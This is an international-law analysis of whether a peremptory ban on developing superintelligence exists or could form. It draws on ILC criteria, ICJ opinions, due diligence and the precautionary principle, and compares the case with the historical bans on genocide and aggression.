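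The United States, home to most of the leading developers, has moved away from legal limits. According to Druzin and colleagues, President Biden issued an order in 2023 to set standards for AI development, and the Trump administration revoked it. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". The Associated Press reported that he also vowed never to "stifle" AI. These events weigh against any claim that the United States accepts a legal ban.

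A few days earlier, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. China described the latter more plainly as an AI dialogue. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the next exchange is due by November. If these talks led to limits that both governments treated as law, those limits would provide practice by the two most important states. So far the two governments have agreed only to talk, which does not show that either thinks the law forbids the danger under discussion.

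Governments also pay for frontier AI. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Earlier that year the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", computing centres for training very large models. None of this money is expressly for superintelligence. A government could consistently fund AI up to some point and regard anything beyond it as unlawful, but no major funder has said where that point lies.

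Officials have voiced concern. Druzin and colleagues quote Oliver Dowden, then Britain's deputy prime minister, who told the General Assembly in 2023 that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority". This is a statement about policy, and it would count towards a customary ban only if he had said that international law required states to prevent the risk or, better, forbade them to create it.

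### The argument from precaution and the right to life

Older, more general rules of international law may impose a duty on states even if no treaty or custom mentions AI. Druzin and colleagues argue that international law already obliges states to act against the risk of extinction from AI, and that scientific uncertainty does not justify waiting.

Druzin and colleagues start from the precautionary principle. Its best-known version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, provides that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation. The principle suits dangers that may be proven only when it is too late to prevent them. As Vanuatu's ambassador to the UN said in the climate negotiations of 1991, "The proof, we fear, will kill us." Druzin and colleagues show that states have since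 applied precaution to chemicals, biotechnology and food safety. They infer that it now extends to AI, where scientists disagree about whether the threat exists.

The next step in the argument relies on the right to life, which appears in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and, Druzin and colleagues argue, in customary international law. A government may not kill people arbitrarily, and it must also protect them from threats that come from others, including companies. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, extends this duty to reasonably foreseeable threats, even if nobody has died yet. The European Court of Human Rights has applied a similar duty to dangerous activities such as a waste site and a reservoir near people's homes. A state must have laws that govern the licensing, operation, security and supervision of such activities. Druzin and colleagues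 reason that if an uncertain threat to many lives can trigger this duty, AI that might kill everyone must trigger it too.

The human rights route also has a practical advantage. People can already bring complaints about the right to life before several courts and committees, but it is hard to find an international court with the power to hear a complaint about precaution alone.

The first step is the less secure one, and Druzin and colleagues acknowledge the authorities against it. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst has argued that in general international law the precautionary principle applies only to the environment. The World Trade Organization (WTO) appeals body said in 1998 that outside environmental law the principle had yet to receive "authoritative formulation". A WTO panel found in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as a general or customary rule.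 Lawyers also disagree about its effect. On a weaker reading, which Druzin and colleagues attribute to James Crawford, the principle can justify a government's decision to regulate but does not oblige it to regulate.

The right to life is also hard to apply to distant dangers. Druzin and colleagues cite a case in which islanders in the Torres Strait, between Australia and New Guinea, complained to the Human Rights Committee that Australia had failed to protect them from rising seas. The Committee was willing to consider threats 10 to 15 years away, but it did not find that Australia had violated the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to act. A government could make the same argument about superintelligence, at least until the danger seemed close. If AI ability leaps suddenly, as some fear, there might be little time left by then.

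Courts also disagree about whether a state owes the duty to people abroad. The Inter-American Court accepts that it can, if activities under the state's control cause the harm. In 2024 the European Court rejected a complaint by six young Portuguese people against 32 other countries over their emissions. This disagreement matters less for extinction, because a system that killed everyone would also kill people within the state, whom it plainly has a duty to protect. A more serious gap is that China has signed the covenant but not ratified it, so the argument applies to China only through custom. The customary duty would have to be as broad as the one that committees and regional courts have drawn from their treaties.

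Even if the argument succeeds, it yields a duty to regulate, and Druzin and colleagues expressly leave the form of regulation to others. They come closest to a ban when they discuss reversing the burden of proof, so that developers would have to show their systems were safe before selling them. The World Charter for Nature, which the General Assembly adopted in 1982, provides that activities "should not proceed" where people do not fully understand their potential adverse effects. Applied to AI, this provision would resemble the conditional ban.

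Druzin and colleagues concede that reversing the burden of proof does not yet have enough international support. The ICJ declined to do so in 2010, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over a pulp mill. Their proposal would keep unsafe products off the market, but it might not stop a laboratory from training a dangerous system and using it only in its own data centre.

### The duty to prevent harm to other countries

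The ICJ's climate opinion of July 2025, which appeared a few months after *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, is a better source for supporters of an AI rule. The opinion is advisory, but it is the court's most detailed account of the customary duty of all states to prevent significant harm to the environment.

The duty was first applied between neighbouring states. In 1941 an arbitral tribunal held that Canada should not have let fumes from a smelter damage farms across the American border. The International Court of Justice has since held that the duty also applies to global environmental concerns, rejecting some governments' argument that it covered only direct harm of this sort and could not apply to climate change, to which everyone contributes. *A landmark climate verdict*, a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, notes that states owe the duty *erga omnes*, though this does not make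 it peremptory.

The duty is one of conduct. A state must act with due diligence, using all the means reasonably available to it to prevent harm, but it does not have to succeed. The ICJ said that governments must have and enforce laws regulating public and private operators, assess risks in advance, and notify and consult other states where necessary. They must do more when the harm is more likely or more serious, and capable states must do more than poor ones. Scientific uncertainty does not excuse delay, because precaution is part of due diligence. This answers one of the objections to Druzin and colleagues, but only within environmental law, and even there the ICJ described precaution as a guide to the duty without declaring it a separate rule.

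This standard would suit AI well because it reaches private developers and would weigh most heavily on the United States and China. It would also close the risk rule's loophole for governments that choose not to investigate, because the ICJ's standard requires states to seek the scientific information they need to judge the danger. A government that had never examined its AI companies would be in breach for that reason alone.

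The main obstacle is that the duty protects the environment. Some AI catastrophes would wreck it, but an engineered pandemic could kill every human being without damaging the environment around them. The ICJ has described the environment as including "the quality of life and the very health of human beings", including generations unborn, and a court could build on this. That would extend the duty considerably, because harm from a machine or a pathogen need not pass through air, water or soil.

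An older judgment avoids the problem because the duty it states is not confined to the environment. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters. In 1949 the ICJ held Albania responsible because it must have known about the mines and had given no warning. The court stated that no state may knowingly let its territory be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states, which is close to the wording of the risk rule. Laying mines in a shipping lane plainly violates those rights, but it is disputed whether training an AI model does so before the model has harmed anyone.

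### From a duty to regulate to a ban

Due diligence can sometimes require a government to refuse permission for an activity. Suppose a company applies to train a system that the government's own scientists think has a one in ten chance of killing everyone, and they know of no safeguard that would lower that risk. Refusal is among the means available to the government, and it is hard to see how anything less would count as diligent. In a case like this, the duty of prevention, if it applies to AI at all, gives the same result as the risk rule.

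If the scientists instead put the chance at one in a million and the company offered strict containment, a licence with conditions might be enough to satisfy due diligence. The full ban would forbid both projects. The conditional ban would forbid both until scientists broadly agreed and the public consented, whatever the government's own experts thought. Due diligence therefore supports the risk rule but gives very little support to the other two versions.

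Climate law also shows that states can have a strict duty to regulate an activity without a duty to ban it. The International Court of Justice, relying on the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, called the risk of climate change "indisputably established" and held states to a stringent standard of diligence. It required regulation, monitoring and best efforts, but did not prohibit the emission of greenhouse gases. There is no equivalent scientific consensus about the danger of AI, so that danger seems unlikely to turn a duty to regulate into a ban when climate change has not.

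Supporters of a ban can reply that states ought to treat dangerous AI more strictly than emissions. A single tonne of carbon dioxide does almost no harm, so it makes sense to manage the total, but a single training run might be fatal. Governments already make a similar distinction when they let people burn some coal but don't let them keep any smallpox. This is a good argument for stricter treatment and may persuade states to adopt it, but it does not show that they already have.

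Nor could the ICJ close the gap by itself. In the climate opinion it repeated its long-standing view that a court cannot "anticipate the law before the legislator has laid it down", and in international law the legislators are states. (The Inter-American Court was bolder in its own 2025 climate opinion, and declared a new peremptory norm.)

### Could the custom form quickly?

Customary international law often takes decades to form, and a rule on AI may be needed sooner. In 1965 the international lawyer Bin Cheng suggested that custom could sometimes be "instant". The UN General Assembly had recently adopted unanimous resolutions declaring that all states were free to explore outer space and that none could claim it as territory. Cheng argued that a custom consists of states' shared belief that a rule is law, and that practice is only evidence of this belief. A rule would therefore exist as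 soon as states agreed that it was law.

Like AI today, space technology in the 1960s was new, advancing quickly, and dominated by two rival powers. Both powers supported the resolutions.

The ICJ has accepted that custom can form quickly, but only through state practice. According to the University of Wrocław's summary, *North See Continental Shelf Cases*, the North Sea judgment held that a short period was "not necessarily a bar" to a new custom, provided that practice during that period was extensive and virtually uniform and included the states whose interests were specially affected. In its 2018 conclusions on custom, the ILC likewise set no minimum period but rejected instant custom, because a general practice always takes some time to develop. That time can be short, as with the continental shelf. President Truman claimed the resources of the seabed off the American coast in 1945,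 other coastal states made their own claims, and by 1958 their basic right to the shelf was already custom or becoming so.

A fast-moving technology can therefore justify a short period. Suppose that in 2027 the United States and China passed laws against developing superintelligence, shut down projects that violated them, and told the General Assembly that international law required this. If other countries with large AI industries did the same, a customary ban could exist within a few years. But states have not agreed to such a ban, and the speed of AI development does not replace their agreement. No General Assembly resolution currently declares any kind of AI development unlawful, and Cheng's theory would need at least that.

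Customary law that forms quickly could also come to permit dangerous AI development. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the satellite passed over dozens of countries without their permission. Those countries did not protest, and states soon accepted a right to orbit over foreign territory. If governments build or sponsor ever more powerful AI and others stay silent, lawyers may later cite the silence as proof that states were free to do it. A government that wants a ban should therefore start stating on the record, in legal terms, that it regards some AI development as unlawful.

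## Which states would have to accept the rule as peremptory?

Suppose governments started to state that international law forbids some AI development, and a customary ban formed. The ban would become jus cogens only if states as a whole also accepted and recognized that no state may derogate from it. This is the second of the criteria that the International Law Commission (ILC) adopted in 2022, and conclusions 6 to 9 explain how to apply it.

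### Law that states may set aside

According to the International Law Commission, the acceptance that makes a rule peremptory is "qualitatively different" from *opinio juris* because it concerns whether states may contract out of the rule. For example, every government regards ambassadors' immunity from arrest as law, but two governments could still agree to let their police arrest each other's diplomats for drunk driving, and no third government would call the agreement void.

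A government might believe that international law forbids it to develop superintelligence, but also that the United States and China could lawfully agree to build it together under joint supervision. That government would accept the ban as law but not as peremptory.

Governments seldom have to say which view they hold, but a lawsuit can force them to. In 1989 Australia and Indonesia signed a treaty on exploiting the seabed between Australia and East Timor, which Indonesia was occupying. Portugal, the former colonial power, sued Australia before the International Court of Justice (ICJ). In its written reply of 1992, Australia accepted that the treaty would be invalid if it conflicted with the right of self-determination, because that right was jus cogens. The statement is good evidence of Australia's view, since Australia was defending the treaty and the concession could have hurt its case.

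Conclusion 8 lists the main forms of evidence. Most of them can show either kind of acceptance, depending on the content:

| Form of evidence | Would suggest that an AI ban is law | Would suggest that it is peremptory |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement | A minister tells the UN that international law forbids the development of superintelligence | The minister adds that no group of states could lawfully exempt itself |
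| Government legal opinion | Official lawyers advise that a planned laboratory would break international law | They advise that a treaty to build a joint laboratory would be void |
| Legislation or constitution | A statute bans development and cites a duty under international law | A constitution bars any treaty that would permit development, citing jus cogens |
| National court decision | A court enforces the customary ban against a developer | A court disregards an agreement that exempts the developer |
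| Treaty provision | The parties declare that the ban already binds all states | They declare that no states may agree to set it aside |
| UN resolution | States affirm a legal duty not to develop | They also declare contrary agreements void |

No single item in the right-hand column would be enough. The International Law Commission wants investigators to weigh the materials together and in context. That means looking at the votes, abstentions and delegates' explanations for a resolution, and counting ratifications and reading reservations for a treaty.

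The ICJ was less exacting when it called the ban on torture peremptory in 2012. It cited several treaties and declarations, the domestic law of almost all states, and the fact that governments regularly denounced torture. Most of this evidence would support an ordinary customary rule equally well. An AI ban may not receive similar leniency, because the torture judgment drew on more than sixty years of declarations and treaties, and governments accused of torture usually deny it instead of claiming a right to do it.

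If the International Court of Justice called an AI ban peremptory, its decision would carry great weight. But under the International Law Commission's (ILC) conclusion 9, the decision would be a subsidiary means of determining whether the rule is peremptory, like the ILC's own work, and would not count as acceptance by states. The ILC gives experts and scholars less weight than international courts, and notes that writers do not always separate the law as it is from the law as they would like it to be. The UN's new scientific panel on AI might count as an expert body, since the General Assembly created it, but it studies AI rather than the legal question of whether states may derogate from a rule.

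### A very large and representative majority

Article 53 of the Vienna Convention refers to acceptance by the community of states "as a whole", which could mean every state or only most of them. Mustafa Yasseen, who chaired the drafting committee at the Vienna conference, told delegates that acceptance by a very large majority would be enough. Switzerland's Federal Tribunal took the same view in 2008.

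The International Law Commission requires acceptance by "a very large and representative majority" of states. A simple majority, such as 97 of the UN's 193 members, is not enough. The Commission set no figure because it regards the assessment as qualitative rather than a mechanical count. The accepting states must also come from different regions, legal systems and cultures.

The International Law Commission's 2019 draft required only "a very large majority" of states, and the Commission later added the word "representative" on Tladi's proposal. Park told the Commission that its drafting committee had also considered "widespread and representative". Most members rejected that phrase because the Commission had already used it in its test for customary law, and repeating it might have blurred the difference between that test and the one for peremptory norms.

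Governments still disagree about how many states are enough. According to the United Nations' *Summary record of the 21st meeting* (2022), Singapore's delegate welcomed the addition of "representative" but wanted the standard to be "virtually all States". If that meant 95% of states, ten governments could block a norm. Jordan supported a large majority if it was representative, and El Salvador and the Nordic countries welcomed the new wording. Australia preferred the convention's phrase, which leaves the number open.

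### How courts have tested other candidates

In *Robert A. Buell v. Betty Mitchell, Warden*, a death penalty case from Ohio, too few states had abolished capital punishment for its prohibition to count as peremptory. The judges noted that only 61 countries, about 32%, had completely abolished it by the end of 1997. They also cited a 1998 UN report with a higher count, in which 102 states (53%) had abolished it and 90 retained it.

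The judges had reasons besides the numbers. By 2001, 147 states had joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which expressly recognizes that the death penalty exists. The judges also saw no sign that the abolitionist countries had acted out of legal obligation rather than for moral or political reasons. An AI ban could fail to become jus cogens for the same reason. Even if a hundred parliaments passed one because they thought it wise, their laws would not show that they regarded it as an international duty, let alone one that no state may set aside.

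One of the three judges, Martha Daughtrey, declined to join this part of the opinion because Buell had raised the point too late. The judgment is also limited as evidence under the ILC's conclusions, because it is direct evidence only of the United States' position. Its survey of other countries is an aid to determining their positions.

The campaign against the death penalty has grown since then but is unfinished. Bessler (2025) argues for a peremptory norm against capital punishment on the ground that executions, and even death sentences, are a form of torture. This would tie the new norm to the prohibition of torture, which states already accept as peremptory. But Bessler is still calling for the new norm to be recognized, and plans for achieving this include more advocacy at the UN.

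A narrower rule did better. In 2002 the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights considered the case of Michael Domingues, whom Nevada had sentenced to death for murders he committed at sixteen. It found that the ban on executing people for crimes committed before the age of eighteen was jus cogens, although the United States still allowed such executions. The commission pointed to widely ratified treaties that made the ban non-derogable and to states that had changed their laws. It also found that acceptance of the ban crossed "political and ideological boundaries". (In human rights treaties, "non-derogable" means that a state may not suspend a rule even in an emergency. This is not quite the same as a bar on agreements to set the rule aside, but it is evidence of how seriously states take the rule.)

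Non-refoulement, the ban on returning people to a country where they face persecution, is a harder case. In *Non-refoulement as custom and jus cogens?* (2016), Costello and Foster write that a peremptory norm must satisfy the normal requirements of custom "and furthermore have that additional widespread endorsement as to its non-derogability". The International Law Commission quotes this passage. An investigator therefore needs evidence both that the rule is custom and that states widely accept that they may not derogate from it.

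There is plenty of evidence that the ban on returning refugees to persecution is law, but less that it is peremptory. The 1951 Refugee Convention contains the ban and forbids reservations to that article. In 2013 the International Criminal Court observed that the ban's peremptory character "finds increasing recognition among States", but it relied partly on an opinion from the UN refugee agency, which is not a state. Increasing recognition may also fall short of acceptance by a very large majority of states. The ban is not on the International Law Commission's list of peremptory norms either, although that list is not exhaustive.

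The Refugee Convention also lets a state return a refugee whom it has reasonable grounds to regard as a danger to its security. Like self-defence, this exception is part of the rule, so it does not rule out peremptory status, but it makes the scope of any peremptory norm uncertain. A ban on returning people to torture has a stronger claim to peremptory status, because the ban on torture is already peremptory. In 1998 the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia cited the ban on such returns to show how far the prohibition of torture extended.

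For both executions and returns, the narrower rule has the stronger claim to peremptory status. For AI, this favours the risk rule over the full ban, since the risk rule covers only development that carries a serious risk of extinction or comparable harm.

### Three invented tallies

Suppose 150 of the 193 UN members, from every region, declare that international law forbids the development of superintelligence and that no state may derogate from the ban. The United States and China do not join them. The 150 are 78% of states, probably a very large majority on the ILC's reading, though not enough for Singapore. The absence of two countries with about a fifth of the world's people would not by itself keep the rule from becoming peremptory, because the test concerns states, not population.

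Much would then depend on which states the other 41 are. If they are scattered small states that have said nothing, the majority looks representative. If they include India, Russia, Japan, Britain and most of the Arab world, it is harder to claim that states across legal systems and cultures accept the rule, even if some from every region do.

Now suppose that only 110 states make the declaration: all 54 African members, all 33 from Latin America and the Caribbean, and 23 others. They would make up 57% of UN members, enough to pass an ordinary General Assembly resolution even if every other state voted against it. Most of the world's governments would then regard the ban as peremptory, but the majority would be neither very large nor representative. The two regions also could not create a peremptory norm for themselves, because in the ILC's view such norms do not apply regionally. They could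 still ban superintelligence among themselves by treaty.

In the third tally, 185 states, including the United States and China, have joined a treaty that allows withdrawal. Participation of 96% would probably satisfy even Singapore, and the majority would be highly representative because it includes both leading AI powers. It is less clear that these states have accepted the ban as peremptory. By ratifying, they have agreed to obey it while they remain parties. They have not necessarily agreed that it binds the eight states outside the treaty, or that no group of states could set it aside.

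States may have accepted a rule as peremptory even if the treaty containing it has an exit clause, although a state that believes nobody may ever set the rule aside would have little reason to reserve a right to leave. The Genocide Convention lets a party denounce it by giving notice at least six months before the end of the current five-year term. The ban on genocide is still among the least disputed peremptory norms. A state that left the convention would no longer have treaty obligations such as accepting the ICJ's jurisdiction over disputes, but it would gain no right to commit genocide. Under Article 43 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, leaving a treaty does not release a state from duties that bind it independently of the treaty.

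The wording of an exit clause can still provide evidence of whether states accept a ban as peremptory. The Genocide Convention does not require a departing state to give any reason, whereas the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lets a party leave if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. A clause like that suggests that the parties expect to put their own security first in an emergency, perhaps by restarting the work that the treaty forbids. If most governments declared at ratification that withdrawal would end inspections and reporting but leave the ban itself in force, the clause would do little to weaken the case for peremptory status, but if they said nothing, the question would remain open.

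### Do the states that host AI developers have a veto?

The International Law Commission's (ILC) test gives no state a formal veto. The ILC cites the legal scholar Christófolo for the view that neither one state nor a very small number can obstruct the formation of a peremptory norm. The majority of states accepting the norm must also represent different regions, legal systems and cultures, and the ILC does not mention military power or technical capacity. If a ban on catastrophically dangerous AI development were already customary law, the United States and China could not, merely by refusing to agree, stop the rest of the world from recognizing it as peremptory.

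But the ban has to become customary law first, and the two countries have more power at that stage. The ICJ looks for practice that includes the states whose interests are specially affected. *Robert A. Buell v. Betty Mitchell, Warden* uses a similar test from an American legal manual, "wide acceptance among the states particularly involved in the relevant activity". The states most involved in frontier AI are the few that host its developers. If they carry on as before and deny any legal duty to stop, a court could find that there is no customary ban for the other 150 states to accept as peremptory.

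Iran's delegate told the General Assembly's legal committee, according to the UN's record, that the standard for jus cogens could be no lower than the standard for custom, and that persistent objection could therefore matter to both. The ILC disagrees about persistent objectors, but its first criterion for jus cogens already ensures that the standard is no lower than the one for custom.

If a court accepted that countries at risk of extinction are also specially affected, the host states would lose their privileged position, though their conduct would still count as evidence against a general practice. The better legal answer is that the host states cannot veto the peremptory status of an existing customary ban, but can probably prevent the custom from forming.

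In practice, a ban would need the acceptance of the countries with frontier laboratories, whatever the legal test requires, because a ban accepted only by other countries would not stop dangerous projects at those laboratories. Judges would also hesitate to declare such a norm over the objections of two permanent members of the Security Council. The International Law Commission observes that the International Court of Justice has been reluctant to pronounce on peremptory norms. Even if the norm existed, an American court might not enforce it. In Buell v. Mitchell, the judges said that a peremptory ban on the death penalty would not have been a sufficient basis for them to strike down Ohio's law, because Congress and the president decide how the country responds to its international obligations.

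This kind of veto need not be permanent. In 2005 the United States Supreme Court ended the execution of people for crimes they committed as minors. It based its ruling on the US Constitution but cited the weight of international opinion in support.

### Scientists, companies and citizens

Most public demands for limits on AI have come from people who do not speak for a state. Under conclusion 7(3), their positions may provide context and help in assessing what states accept, but they cannot form part of that acceptance. A former president or retired admiral's signature on the Statement on Superintelligence therefore does not count as acceptance by a state. Iran's delegate wanted the ILC to make clear that public statements count only if state organs or agents make them in an official capacity.

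Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026. Their endorsements matter politically because a ban would restrain these two companies before almost anyone else. But neither company can accept a rule on behalf of the United States, and either can withdraw its endorsement without consulting a government. If an American delegate cited the letter at the UN while declaring that international law forbade some AI development, the declaration would count as evidence of American acceptance, and the letter would help explain why the government had made it.

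Private organisations can also help establish what governments think. The judges in Buell's case used figures from Amnesty International, which had counted 99 countries that had abolished the death penalty in law or in practice. A research group could make a similar count for AI by collecting statutes, votes and official statements from 193 countries. That count might be very useful, though the group's own opinion of the ban would carry no weight as acceptance by states.

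Some bodies have a larger role because of the mandate states have given them. Park told the International Law Commission (ILC) that some actors only provide context, while the Red Cross's mandate, by its nature, includes helping to assess whether states have accepted a norm. No AI organisation has a comparable mandate. If states created an inspectorate by treaty, its reports on how governments understood their duties might carry similar weight. The Nordic countries found the distinction between these actors too vague and asked the ILC to clarify who the "other actors" were.

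One objection to leaving acceptance to states is that superintelligence could kill people whose governments have never consulted them about it, and some of those governments may be racing to build it. In 2016 Canada suggested, though not with AI in mind, that the ILC extend the idea of acceptance and recognition to other entities, such as international and non-governmental organisations.

The International Law Commission replied that, under current international law, the acceptance of states is what counts. It had considered the same question in 1982, while drafting rules on treaties with international organisations. It thought then about referring to the "international community as a whole", without the words "of States", but kept them because states were the ones called on to establish or recognize peremptory norms.

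This is a sound answer about existing law, but it does not explain why the people at risk *should* have no direct say. A better defence of excluding them is that nobody has agreed on who would speak for them. The people who signed the Statement on Superintelligence chose themselves, and they are a tiny share of humanity. It might also be hard to limit who else gets a say. If campaign groups could help create binding law because AI affects their members, AI companies would claim a voice on the same ground, and they have more money and a direct interest in the result.

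## How did the bans on aggression and genocide become peremptory, and is the AI case comparable?

The bans on genocide and aggression are among the few rules that states have accepted as peremptory, and both are recent enough to trace almost year by year. In 1910 a government could lawfully go to war to gain territory, and no general rule of international law prohibited it from massacring its own citizens. By 1966 the International Law Commission (ILC) was citing the ban on force as a clear example of jus cogens. Supporters of an AI ban might hope for a similar change in the law.

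### Genocide, 1944 to 2006

The Polish lawyer Raphael Lemkin coined the word "genocide" in 1944 to describe what Germany was doing to Jews and other peoples in occupied Europe. After the war, the Allied tribunal at Nuremberg punished German leaders for many of the killings as crimes against humanity. But it confined itself to crimes connected with the war, so its judgment did not cover what the Nazis had done to German Jews before September 1939.

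Ten weeks after that judgment, in December 1946, the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted resolution 96(I), which affirmed that genocide was a crime under international law and called for a treaty. The resolution was not binding and the word "genocide" was two years old, but no government disputed that genocide was a crime. The Assembly adopted the Genocide Convention on 9 December 1948 by 56 votes to none. In Article I the parties "confirm" that genocide is a crime, which implies that the ban predated the treaty.

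The *Written Statement of the Government of the United States of America* (1951), submitted to the International Court of Justice, traces the convention's origin to the "inhuman and barbarous practices" before and during the Second World War, when whole religious, racial and national minorities faced deliberate extermination.

The submission came from a case about reservations. The Soviet Union and several allies had accepted the convention except for certain parts, chiefly the power of the International Court of Justice (ICJ) to hear disputes. Other states objected, and the General Assembly asked the ICJ whether a state could make such a reservation and still count as a party. The court answered, by seven votes to five, that a state could if the reservation was compatible with the convention's object and purpose.

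The *Advisory Opinion Concerning Reservations to the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (1951) found that the principles underlying the convention bound states "even without any conventional obligation", though the convention had only about thirty parties at the time. Because the ban was general international law, it had in effect met the first criterion the ILC later set out for jus cogens.

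In 1951, the ICJ observed that the parties to a convention like the Genocide Convention have no interests of their own in it, only a common interest in achieving its purposes. The court did not discuss derogation, but if it was right, two states have nothing of their own to bargain away by agreeing to set the ban aside.

The ICJ first expressly called the ban on genocide peremptory in 2006, saying in a case between Congo and Rwanda that this was "assuredly" so. Hardly anyone doubted it by then. Lobo, in *'Here Be Dragons'* (2024), calls the ban's status undisputed. Simon, in *Universal Wrongs* (2016), finds much of jus cogens mysterious but defends the ban on genocide as its one firm core.

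Trials contributed little to making the ban on genocide peremptory. The first conviction for genocide by an international court came in 1998, when the UN tribunal for Rwanda convicted a mayor, Jean-Paul Akayesu. Governments were responding to the Holocaust, and they recorded their position in the resolution and the treaty within four years of Lemkin's book. They repeated that position for decades afterwards, and none claimed a right to commit genocide.

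Britain did not join the Genocide Convention until 1970, and the United States did not join until 1988. Their absence did not prevent the ban on genocide from becoming peremptory, because both had voted for the convention and neither claimed to be exempt from its central rule. An AI ban might likewise become peremptory without the United States joining a treaty, if the American government accepted the ban itself.

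### Aggression, 1928 to 2010

In August 1928 fifteen states, including Germany, Italy and Japan, signed the Kellogg–Briand Pact, renouncing war as an instrument of national policy. By the late 1930s more than sixty states, most of those then independent, had joined. The pact provided no penalties and did not define war. Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931 without declaring war, Italy conquered Ethiopia a few years later, and in 1939 Germany attacked Poland.

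The pact had more effect at Nuremberg. The defendants argued that aggressive war had not been a crime when they waged it. The tribunal replied that states had made such wars illegal by renouncing them in the pact, and that people who planned and waged an illegal war were committing a crime. It convicted twelve men of crimes against peace. The pact did not mention crimes or individuals, so the reasoning was open to challenge, but the General Assembly endorsed the judgment's principles in December 1946.

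By then Article 2(4) of the UN Charter of 1945 had set a broader rule, which forbids the threat or use of force against any state, whether or not anyone calls it war. The Charter allows self-defence and force authorised by the Security Council. In 1966 the ILC called the Charter's ban on force a "conspicuous example" of jus cogens, and in 2001 it wrote that the ban on aggression was "generally agreed" to be peremptory.

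The International Law Commission described the ban on aggression as peremptory in 1966, eight years before governments agreed on what aggression was. The definition that the General Assembly adopted in 1974 lists acts such as invasion, bombardment and blockade. In 2010 the members of the International Criminal Court agreed in Kampala on a definition of the crime of aggression, which covers only leaders and only manifest violations of the UN Charter. About 35 states had ratified the Kampala amendments when they took effect in 2018. Both texts clarified the ban, but they came too late to have made it peremptory.

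Lawyers seeking judicial authority that the ban on force is jus cogens usually cite *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). Nicaragua had sued over American support for the contras, rebels fighting its government, and over the mining of its harbours. The ICJ held that the United States had broken the customary ban on force. It quoted the ILC's description of the ban as a "conspicuous example" of jus cogens, and noted that Nicaragua had called it jus cogens and that the United States had quoted scholars who did. The court did not expressly call the ban jus cogens itself, and lawyers still disagree about how much it meant to endorse.

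The ICJ also held that a custom can exist even though states often break it. If a state breaks a rule and defends itself by claiming an exception, its defence confirms the rule. Most invaders have claimed an exception. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, for example, it reported to the Security Council that it was acting in self-defence.

States renounced war by treaty before the Second World War. The treaty failed to prevent that war, but judges could rely on it afterwards. The UN Charter then made the ban on aggression nearly universal, and states kept repeating it even while breaking it. This history is more encouraging for an AI ban than the history of the genocide ban, because governments renounced war when many people still saw it as a normal tool of policy. But they did so only a decade after the First World War, which had killed about ten million soldiers.

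### Six points of comparison

| | Genocide | Aggression | Proposed AI prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Millions already murdered when states acted | Two world wars | A risk, with no comparable disaster so far |
| State of mind | Intent to destroy a group | Deliberate use of force | Usually recklessness, or an honest belief that the system is safe |
| Victims | A national, ethnic, racial or religious group | The attacked state and its people | Everyone, including the developing state's own people |
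| Defenders and benefits | No government defends it | Once a lawful tool of policy; governments now claim exceptions | Governments fund frontier AI openly and expect to gain from it |
| Definition | Agreed in 1948 | Agreed only in 1974, but with a clear core | Disputed, and different in each version |
| Earlier treaty | Genocide Convention (1948) | Kellogg–Briand Pact (1928) and UN Charter (1945) | None |

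Open support for AI development is a serious legal obstacle to a peremptory ban, and the lack of an agreed definition is a lesser one. The other four differences mainly explain why states would be slower to accept the ban.

**Harm.** Neither of the ILC's criteria requires a disaster to have happened. International law already forbids some conduct before anyone comes to harm. The UN Charter bans threats of force, and the Genocide Convention makes it a crime to incite genocide even if nobody acts on the incitement. The deaths of the 1940s mattered because they meant that no delegate in 1946 could call genocide a speculative danger. Delegates can still say this about human extinction from AI. A smaller disaster might persuade governments, for example if a system that its developers could not control killed a million people, but it would be reckless to count on a warning of that size.

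**State of mind.** A court needs proof of intent to convict a person of genocide. But whether a state must have acted with a particular intent to be responsible for breaking international law depends on the rule. A state would break the full ban by developing superintelligence or letting someone else do so, whatever its intentions, just as a government cannot justify an invasion by sincerely believing that its neighbours will be better off. The risk rule does require knowledge, which makes a breach harder to prove but would not stop the rule from becoming peremptory. The difference between deliberate and careless harm matters more politically, because people are usually angrier at a murderer than at a careless driver, even if the driver kills more people.

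**Victims.** The AI ban would protect every state, so it fits the idea of an obligation *erga omnes* at least as well as the ban on aggression does. The obstacle is again political. Unlike an invader, who hopes to gain at someone else's expense, a government that believed the warnings would expect to lose along with everyone else, so it would have a strong reason to stop even without a law. Those that continue presumably doubt the warnings, or expect a rival to build the system anyway. The AI ban also lacks an obvious constituency, since everyone has an interest in avoiding extinction but few people organise around it. The genocide ban had Lemkin, who lost dozens of relatives in the Holocaust and spent the rest of his life campaigning against genocide. Small states that feared their neighbours had good reason to keep repeating the ban on force at the UN.

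A ban can become jus cogens without an earlier treaty, because custom is enough, but treaties helped the bans on aggression and genocide by giving governments agreed wording to repeat. AI has no equivalent treaty. The Council of Europe's AI convention leaves bans to each party. Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Promoting and Advancing Human Rights in Global AI Ecosystems* (2025) mentions the Global Digital Compact, which the General Assembly adopted in September 2024, but the compact's commitments are not binding. A future AI treaty might help without being nearly universal, since the ICJ treated the principles of the Genocide Convention as binding on all states when few had joined. However, no state outside that convention contested its principles.

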